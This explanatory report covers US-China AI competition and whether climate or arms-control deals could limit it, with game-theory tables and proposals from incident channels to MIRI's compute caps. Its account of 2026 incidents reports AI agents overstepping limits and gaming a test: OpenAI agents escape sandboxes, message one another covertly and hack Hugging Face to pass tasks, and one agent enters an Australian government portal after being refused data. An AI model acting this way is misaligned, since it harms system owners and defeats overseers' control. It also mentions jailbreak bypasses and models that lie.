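# US-China competition over AI, and whether climate or arms-control agreements offer a model for limiting it

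## The competition and the kinds of agreement under discussion

The United States and China lead the world in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Both governments expect these models to strengthen them militarily and economically, and each fears that slowing down would give the other an advantage. The idea of limiting the competition by agreement has recently moved from academic papers into diplomacy. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the results. People who want the two countries to go further often cite climate treaties and Cold War arms-control agreements as precedents.

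Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, and no such system exists yet. Since September 2026, the US government has also used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) traces the change to Trump's dislike of the older word. When American officials speak of SI, they usually mean present-day AI.

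### Who builds the models, and what the two governments want

Private companies build the leading models in both countries. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the best-known Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two simultaneous races, one among about five companies (possibly as few as two or as many as a dozen) and one between two superpowers.

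The US government regulates its AI companies lightly. In a legislative framework of March 2026, the White House urged Congress not to create a new federal regulator for AI and to block state laws that conflict with the national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance". In June Trump signed an order asking some developers to submit powerful new models for voluntary government review 30 days before release. The federal body that tests models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson estimates is less than a senior researcher at a top laboratory earns.

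The US government regulates AI companies lightly but still works with them on military and intelligence operations. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced a strategy for an "AI-first warfighting force", and the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude model alongside Palantir's targeting software in its operations against Iran. Ferguson thinks that press accounts almost certainly exaggerate how much AI mattered there, but that they still frighten America's adversaries. Gordon Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. In the same month the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. An American developer can therefore receive a sudden order on security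 grounds even though it faces few general rules.

Chinese developers routinely deal with the government, and do so earlier. Over four years, Chinese regulators have built a system that requires models to be registered and tested, backed by technical standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, judges that they did this without dramatically slowing innovation.

The two governments state fairly similar aims for AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has said that if America does not win in AI, "then it's game over". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and said the United States was proud to lead the world in AI. China's State Council aimed, in its 2017 development plan, to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with growth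 and national defence among the plan's purposes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can.

Chinese officials also talk about the dangers of AI. Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, has called for more research on the risks of frontier technologies and for special protection of "national strategic assets". Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Goldstein thinks China's interest in safeguards serves largely to weaken the American advantage, whereas Ferguson regards China's fear of a more advanced rival as rational. Public statements cannot settle this, since China would have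 reason to make them whether it was afraid or stalling.

### Why the next generation of models is a security matter

Much of the alarm concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. In June 2026 Anthropic reported on its progress toward this. Its typical engineer was producing eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, its models wrote about 80 percent of that code, and the length of the tasks that models could reliably finish alone was doubling roughly every four months. These figures are self-reported, and more code does not necessarily mean faster discovery. But if research does speed up in this way, a small lead could grow faster than the country behind can close it, and that possibility makes governments reluctant to be second.

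A new AI model can also turn out to be usable as a weapon when nobody set out to build one. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model named Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. By Goldstein's account it found more than ten thousand, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. An attacker needs only one such flaw, so a defender has to find and patch them all. Anthropic estimated that others would match the model within six to 18 months, which Ferguson argues gave the United States at least six months with a capability China lacked. He compares the period to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and thinks a Chinese leader might consider acting before the gap grew.

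Another risk is that nobody stays in control. Anthropic warned that the rare cases in which today's models act against their developers' intentions could compound as models build their successors. Goldstein goes much further and predicts that the time between innovations will shrink from months to seconds. He gives no evidence, and his prediction is hard to reconcile with the limits Ferguson lists, such as the supply of chips, electricity and skilled people. Anthropic's more modest warning gained some support within weeks.

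### How AI agents reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. The agents got around this through a service that OpenAI ran so that models could install software packages. They left messages for one another in the service and exploited it to send requests to the internet.

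On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed online. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on the company's servers, and a day later they had administrator-level access to several groups of them. They were looking for a way to pass the test. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The effort did not improve their scores. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

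Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, confirmed that about 1,200 agents had used the unsanctioned channel (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and said that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable.

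An earlier intrusion, in mid-June, came to light later. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines was refused data it had asked for, then entered an old portal of Australia's social services agency on its own initiative. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the agent copied unpublished health statistics and internal files, though apparently no personal data. OpenAI found the problem on August 11 and told the government on September 10, in an email to a general address that staff checked once a day. The emails and text messages behind Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) suggest that the company was not responsible for all of the delay. By September Australia knew of at least four such intrusions into government sites, and its government has since decided to make companies report them immediately.

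In the United States, OpenAI's agents behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the same summer. They found developer keys at the Department of Education and reposted material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that all of the information was already public. OpenAI still paused the training of its latest models within hours of disclosing the incidents.

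These events gave the September summit a concrete subject. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argued beforehand that efforts to control AI lacked time more than chips or money, and that the two countries could work together to create more of it. Trump took a different view, telling reporters days after the summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

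### Why rivals race, and why they may still cooperate

Political scientists call this situation a security dilemma. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, so both arm even though neither planned an attack. An American programme to find software flaws may be meant only for defence, but it can also find flaws in Chinese networks, and officials in Beijing have to plan for that.

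Game theory helps show when such a race is avoidable. Suppose each government can either race or hold back, and we score the outcomes for one of them from worst to best. This gives two possible games, depending on which of the top two outcomes that government prefers. The scores are only illustrative.

| Outcome for one government | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
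| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the other races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If the other side holds back, racing is worth 4 and holding back is worth 3. If the other side races, racing is worth 2 and holding back is worth 1. Both sides therefore race and end with 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. Trust does not change the choice, because if *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 1 + 2*p* on average and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*, which is always more. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating, can alter the choice.

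In the assurance game each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to show restraint too. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is now worth 1 + 3*p* and racing 2 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. That threshold depends on how bad it is to be the only one holding back. According to an essay in Lawfare, the participants in the AI race believe that whoever wins will rule the world, and the essay warns that coming second could mean annihilation. If the score for that outcome drops from 1 to −5, a government has to be more than 87.5 percent sure that the other side will hold back before it does so itself. This is why so much of the debate concerns verification, the means by which parties check that the others are keeping an agreement.

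Free-riding, or benefiting from others' restraint without showing any, is a separate difficulty that grows with the number of players. If the United States and China both slowed down to make AI safer, a company in a third country could benefit from the added safety while it caught up.

None of this rules out cooperation between hostile states. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that arms control is a form of military cooperation between potential enemies, who share an interest in making war less likely, limiting its violence if it comes, and spending less on preparing for it. On this view, an agreement need not reduce the number of weapons, and even a telephone line between governments can count.

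### Four kinds of agreement

The proposals now under discussion differ mainly in how much each government would have to give up.

**Incident channels**, direct lines through which two governments warn each other of dangerous AI events, are the least demanding kind of agreement. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set one up. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. In the Australian case, the warning went to a mailbox that staff opened once a day, which suggests what happens without a proper line. A channel also needs an agreed definition of "incident" and a named contact at each end, and neither government has published these.

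**Shared testing standards** would go a step further by having the two countries use common methods to check models for dangerous abilities. Bessent said in November that he expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Carnegie Endowment argues that both sides would gain, because the next advance in testing could as easily come from China as from America. The objection is that a good test for a dangerous ability reveals something about the ability. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) accepts that cooperation between rivals carries risks, which governments should weigh before they start.

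**Limits on use** restrict what governments do with AI but leave developers free to build what they like. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains this, so for now the understanding rests on his account alone. Nobody has said which actions count as major.

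**Limits on development** are the most ambitious kind of agreement, because they would restrict the competition itself. Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of AI capabilities without stopping it. A cap sets a ceiling, for example on the computation a developer may use to train one model. A pause temporarily halts the training of more capable models. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published in AI Frontiers, describes a plan to place inspectors alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, with the right to question employees and examine the hardware. Anthropic thinks a real slowdown would require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. No government has signed an agreement of this kind, and Kyle Chan, a fellow of the Brookings Institution quoted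 in The Straits Times, called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### The three views

Opinion on what to do falls into three broad camps. The first wants the United States to stay ahead and would negotiate any agreement later, from a position of strength, if at all. The second wants Washington and Beijing to agree to binding limits on development while they still can, arguing that a lead would not protect either country from a technology its makers may fail to control. The third doubts that either government would accept such limits now and would start with small agreements on incidents, testing and military use, which might in time make larger ones possible. The camps disagree about facts as much as values, mainly on five questions: how strongly rivalry forces a race; how it matters that Taiwan, which China claims, makes most of the world's advanced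 chips; what can be learned from climate and arms-control agreements; whether each country could detect the other's cheating; and what would make a deal last once one side saw a chance to gain by leaving it.

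## The case for staying ahead first

Americans who argue for staying ahead first believe that the country with the best AI will be able to overpower the others, and that this country must not be China. They disagree about how fast to develop it. Trump and senior members of his administration want American developers to go as fast as they can. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to keep a lead over China but use some of it to make AI safer and to bargain with Beijing. Researchers at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, take a similar but more tentative position.

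### What a lead would give

Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee in January 2026 that AI would determine who can lead in virtually all other technologies, military and commercial. FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, published his testimony (2026).

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei illustrates how large the advantage could be by imagining a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could put 10 million of them to work on military strategy, 10 million on manufacturing drones, 10 million on weapons research, and so on. He thinks a country even three years behind could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

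Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on two ways the competition might go, describes how a lead in AI would spread to other fields. Better models would shorten research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and an army could field a new ability in targeting or hacking within weeks. The lead would also reinforce itself, because a company with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, which then get more out of the same compute.

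The comparison with swordsmen is a guess, and three years is several times the gap researchers now measure. Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld from general release in April, is firmer evidence. It helped the makers of the Firefox web browser fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

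### Why a Chinese lead worries them

Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest, which has limited how much they could repress. Anthropic fears that powerful AI would remove this limit. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications, and it says China exports such tools to other autocracies. China's military also buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

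The company also doubts that Chinese developers would be careful. As of 2025, only three of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese laboratories also often publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which lets anyone remove the safeguards.

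These comparisons come from a competitor and an American agency, though Anthropic also cites an independent assessment that found a similar result for a newer Chinese model. A model that refuses malicious requests can still misbehave in other ways, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian portal in 2026 were American.

### Winning without slowing down

Trump's position is that "whoever wins AI wins", Kumari reports in *AI slow down* (2026). On September 14, two days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump said that such calls were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). His position had not softened by the time of the Shenzhen summit.

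Bessent had made the same case a few days before Trump. If China pulled away on AI, he said, "then nothing else would matter", and he implied that even the large American defence budget would not protect the country. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* notes that he seemed to be addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. Talk of a race is useful in domestic arguments as well as foreign ones, and it also supports the administration's trade policy. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out to promote exports of American AI technology so that other countries would build on American chips and models.

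Mahnken (2025), a defence scholar, told a House committee that the United States could fail in two ways. It could slow down out of fear of AI until China overtook it, or it could carelessly let China take its innovations and data. He argued that limiting Chinese access would not be enough, because a country cannot win a competition by defence alone.

The strongest form of the argument adds that Washington cannot see what Chinese laboratories are doing, so it would accept the disadvantages of restraint without knowing whether China had done anything in return. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a very bad outcome for the side that holds back alone. If AI also speeds up AI research, the United States might never recover from that outcome.

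The conclusion holds only if falling behind China is worse than building AI that nobody controls, which is why people who take the danger of losing control seriously tend to leave this camp. Its members also disagree about what winning requires. Pottinger wants to stop selling advanced chips to China, and he told Congress that the administration's decision to sell it Nvidia's H200 chips was undermining Trump's own goal.

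### Keeping a lead and using it

Anthropic wants the United States to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Its paper contrasts a 2028 in which American models are that far ahead with one in which Chinese models trail by only a few months. In a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A comfortable lead would ease both pressures. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large.

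Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes further and says that developers must slow down. He had thought this pointless in 2023, when models were so weak that studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two spent studying today's models and making them safer could greatly reduce the danger.

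His plan has three steps, and he does not insist on taking them strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company would admit **embedded evaluators**, outsiders with access like an employee's, who would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, including during training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what they would get, down to desks, badges and company laptops. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
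2. Companies in **democratic countries** would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate.
3. Democratic governments would seek **agreements with authoritarian ones**, as far as they could verify compliance.

For the last step, he wants either strong verification or terms so limited that a country could not gain a decisive military advantage by cheating. Kumari lists the possibilities he describes, starting with a ban on certain dangerous uses, such as help with biological weapons. Common testing of models and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would both require more of each government. He thinks a broad slowdown would be much harder to agree on because each side would gain so much by cheating.

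Until there is such an agreement, Amodei says, the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He wants an extra year or two, but most estimates put the present lead at well under a year. He therefore combines pacing with tighter limits on chips and measures against the theft and copying of models, and expects these to widen the lead over three to five years. But he also expects that within a year there will be a swarm capable of seizing the internet, well before the extra time would be available. Any part of the lead the United States used for safety work would also no longer be available to bargain with.

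Amodei had not resolved this by November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He asks instead for American legislation with risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress are more hesitant. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, so they look for measures worth taking even if the danger proves small. They reject anything that would systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories or countries. If pacing became necessary, they would have the government define when automated AI research becomes dangerous and then push companies to move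 resources from the riskiest work to safer uses. They want to extend the lead over China to buy time and increase American leverage, while also developing verification technology. Verification matters because a lead gives the United States leverage only if there is some agreement it could trust.

Anthropic has money at stake. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown would preserve its lead, and limits on Chinese developers would weaken its cheaper competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both welcomed the proposal even though their companies trail Anthropic. Their support is some evidence that the case for a slowdown isn't purely self-interested, but both men would also gain from weaker Chinese competition.

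### Beijing's answer

China's Foreign Ministry answered Amodei's September essay within two days. Spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also quotes the newspaper's charge that the plan would shut China out of global AI governance.

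The two governments were already arguing about distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. On September 8 American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. The ministry also accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", KPBS reports.

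Global Times describes the contents of the essay fairly accurately. Amodei does want to keep chips and chip-making machines from China while American companies slow down on terms they choose. Some Western readers had already seen his thinking this way. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* made the Cold War comparison in June about his earlier essay, which proposed a coalition of democracies. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* agrees with him about the scale of the danger, and for that reason considers such a coalition too narrow to manage it. It proposes that the United Nations take up verification, drawing on the experience of arms control.

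Guo's appeal for cooperation, as KPBS reports it, includes no offer to slow Chinese developers. China has a reason to hold back such an offer until it catches up, because an agreement signed while the United States was two years ahead could keep China in second place. American supporters of a lead want to wait until the gap is wider, and Chinese leaders have an equally good reason to wait until it is narrower. Both could keep postponing talks about serious limits while the technology improves.

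### What "leading" means

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Different countries could lead in mathematics, cyber attack, robotics or the number of factories that use AI. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. China would have a serious advantage, whatever the benchmark scores, if it could launch cyber attacks on American weapons and infrastructure that the United States could not detect or recover from.

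A lead in models also takes time to turn into power. Drones need minerals, factories, engineers and trained units. Aaron Estes, a former American defence official quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, argues that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them fastest, has the operational data and connects them to command systems. China is well placed in some of these respects. Kumari reports that, according to one platform, Chinese models can do about 75 percent of the engineering tasks it tracks at around a fifth of the cost of American models, though American models are still better at the hardest tasks.

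Anthropic accepts part of this. It lists domestic adoption and worldwide distribution as separate fronts in the competition and warns that China could win on them with slightly worse models. Whether better models will eventually matter more than everything else remains in dispute. They would matter most if they could design weapons, factories and their own successors, as Amodei expects. If research continues to depend on slow physical experiments and production, the other strengths Bauschard lists will matter more.

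The critics also ask what the winner would do next. *Winning Arms Races*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, recalls that American scientists began work on the atomic bomb to beat Hitler to it and carried on after it became obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. Once the United States had the bomb, other countries, above all the Soviet Union, immediately wanted one too. Amodei's answer is a growing coalition of democracies that shares chips and other benefits with its members and puts countries that stay outside at a disadvantage. People who want to win but have no such plan have to hope that the lead lasts. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the idea behind that hope, that whoever first builds human-level AI wins for good.

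A large American lead could also make war more likely, if Ferguson is right that a Chinese leader might act before the gap grew. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics that listed a move against Taiwan and disruption of the American effort among the possible responses. Anthropic, by contrast, expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. Deterrence works best on a government that expects to be safe if it does nothing. If Chinese leaders thought the gap would become permanent, the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic wants could frighten them more than the present gap of several months.

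### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

Trump and Amodei assume that Chinese developers would keep advancing at about the same rate if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, questioned this in December 2026. It estimates that China is about six to seven months behind, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if it could not fast-follow, meaning learn from the leader's models, methods and publications instead of making the discoveries itself. The newsletter compares China to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding behind another, and who would lose some of that shelter if the front rider slowed down.

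The estimate of the current gap comes largely from the research group Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Yusuf Mahmood told Congress in April 2026 that this was the generally accepted figure. But Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their strongest models private for months. ChinaTalk's author would personally add about two months for this, making the gap about nine months, more than the newsletter's headline figure.

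The Institute for Progress used compute to estimate how large the American lead would be without fast-following. It calculated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute then used evidence such as DeepSeek's published experiments to estimate that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, to a figure close to Epoch's. ChinaTalk thinks fast-following shortens it somewhat more, because Chinese companies can also wait a few months and buy training data more cheaply, copy proven techniques or steal secrets. It warns that evidence on distillation is scarce and that other estimates vary a good deal.

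These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of its lead the United States would lose by limiting compute. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. The table shows the lead that would remain if the United States cut its compute and China did not. One result assumes that fast-following would still erase half of the lead, and a harsher one assumes that it would still erase 6.5 months.

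| American advantage in compute | Lead from compute alone | Lead left if China wins back half | Lead left if China wins back 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (the present estimate) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | none |

Giving up half of their compute would shorten American companies' lead by between one and a half and three and a half months. This fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on inputs would use up a sizable part of the lead but probably not eliminate it. Giving up three quarters would be much riskier. The calculation assumes that each doubling of compute will continue to add the same number of months to the lead, which may not hold if AI takes over more of the research. A country that barred its companies from using AI to automate research could then lose more of its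 lead than the table shows.

Delaying releases would put less of the American lead at risk. Suppose American companies kept building but tested each new model for an extra six months before releasing it. Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from, which would slow their progress too, so the true gap would stay about the same and might even widen. Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, has roughly estimated how much open models owe to different sources. *America First* similarly concludes from his estimates that coordinated pacing by American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere too, though it describes this as speculation.

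Delaying releases would make released models safer, but it would not pace AI development, because capabilities would keep growing inside the companies. It also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own tests.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* supports the same conclusion for lighter rules. It assumes that the US has about ten times as much compute as China, and estimates that the safety measures campaigners concretely ask for would cost perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If that means 2 percent of compute, the US would lose about three days of its lead, by the arithmetic above. The estimate does not cover a full pause, but the blog notes that most people who want a pause want China to join it.

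The assumption most open to challenge is that China needs American models as much as these estimates suggest. Chinese developers have found ways to do more with less compute. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more compute can run more experiments and so should find more of these improvements, and that Chinese inventions spread to American companies too. American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new protections, which include hiding a model's full reasoning, have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts, the American lead should grow and leave more room to slow down. But delaying releases would do less to hold China back, because it would already be learning less from each one.

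The protections are weakest for programming. When a model writes and tests software on a customer's computer, the customer can see its actions even if its reasoning is hidden, and a Chinese developer can train on those actions. China also appears to have copied most in programming, and ChinaTalk judges it closest to the United States in that skill. An average gap of seven months therefore probably overstates the American lead in programming, which matters more than any other skill for cyber attacks and for building the next generation of AI.

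## The case for binding limits agreed by the United States and China

Supporters of binding limits think that a lead of a few months over China would protect nobody if the winner could not control what it built. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that superintelligence would threaten people everywhere, wherever it was built, and that letting American companies race ahead would gain only a couple of months. Washington and Beijing would therefore share an interest in nobody building it yet, however much they distrust each other.

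### A danger both countries would share

The argument depends on how hard it is to align an AI system, which means making it pursue the goals its makers intend. A model's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can read from them why the model made a particular choice, or edit them to give it a particular goal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that developers cannot reliably stop today's models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Controlling something much smarter than people should be harder. A system that escaped its makers' control in California would be as dangerous to China as to the United States.

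Nobody knows how likely this is. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents gave a lower chance, and all were guessing about a technology that does not exist. MIRI argues that nuclear regulators already act on risks hundreds of times smaller.

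A risk of this size could turn the race from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each government prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will hold back too. Suppose a government scores 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 1 for holding back alone. Suppose also that any race, even by one side, carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster that both would score at −10. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10, or 2.6, so a government does better to hold back if the other does. If the other races, racing too (0.8) is still better than holding back (−0.1). Restraint therefore makes sense for a government that is at least 70 percent sure the other will hold back. If the chance of disaster is only 5 percent, racing alone is worth 3.3, and both sides still race.

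Both governments would therefore have to believe that the risk is large. Scher and colleagues concede that neither was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They add that a halt would give governments time to deal with mass unemployment, AI-assisted biological weapons and the concentration of power, so a government could support one without accepting the argument about extinction.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a joint pause as a game. Under the payoffs it assumes, both countries gain, because the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development fall while neither country loses ground to the other. The paper also finds that if the country behind keeps racing, the leader's domestic pacing rules can make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but the world as a whole more likely to suffer one. This counts against Amodei's idea of slowing the democracies first, at least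 if Chinese developers do not slow down with them.

### Why two governments might be enough

Companies cannot limit AI development by themselves. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that any company can slow its own work but not its rivals', and that investors push all of them to go faster. The Information, a technology news outlet, estimates that Anthropic alone made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments that last for years.

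Governments have a better chance because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which very few firms can make. The main one is TSMC in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to reproduce this supply chain.

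Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They expect Washington and Beijing to be able to bring in nearly all other countries, by offering security and access to AI infrastructure or by threatening sanctions.

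### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, would stop development until superintelligence could be built safely. Training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, so nobody could train a new model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

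The agreement would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, so 16 running at full speed would pass the lower threshold in about a week but need two years to reach the upper one. A small hidden cluster could therefore do some unapproved work but could not train anything close to today's best models.

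The most controversial part is a ban on research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say they dislike the idea but cannot see how to do without it. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run small enough to need no approval would produce as good a model as a run at the upper limit does now. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

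Proponents of a ban on research into new AI training methods think it is workable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that the permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. A new method would be a sign of forbidden research. Self-driving cars and other narrow applications would stay legal.

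An executive council of the United States and China would govern the agreement and could later admit other powers. The halt would have no end date and could last for decades. The conditions for lifting it might include several years of success in solving alignment problems, wide agreement that the methods work, controls on misuse, and a single AI project that the whole world could monitor. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

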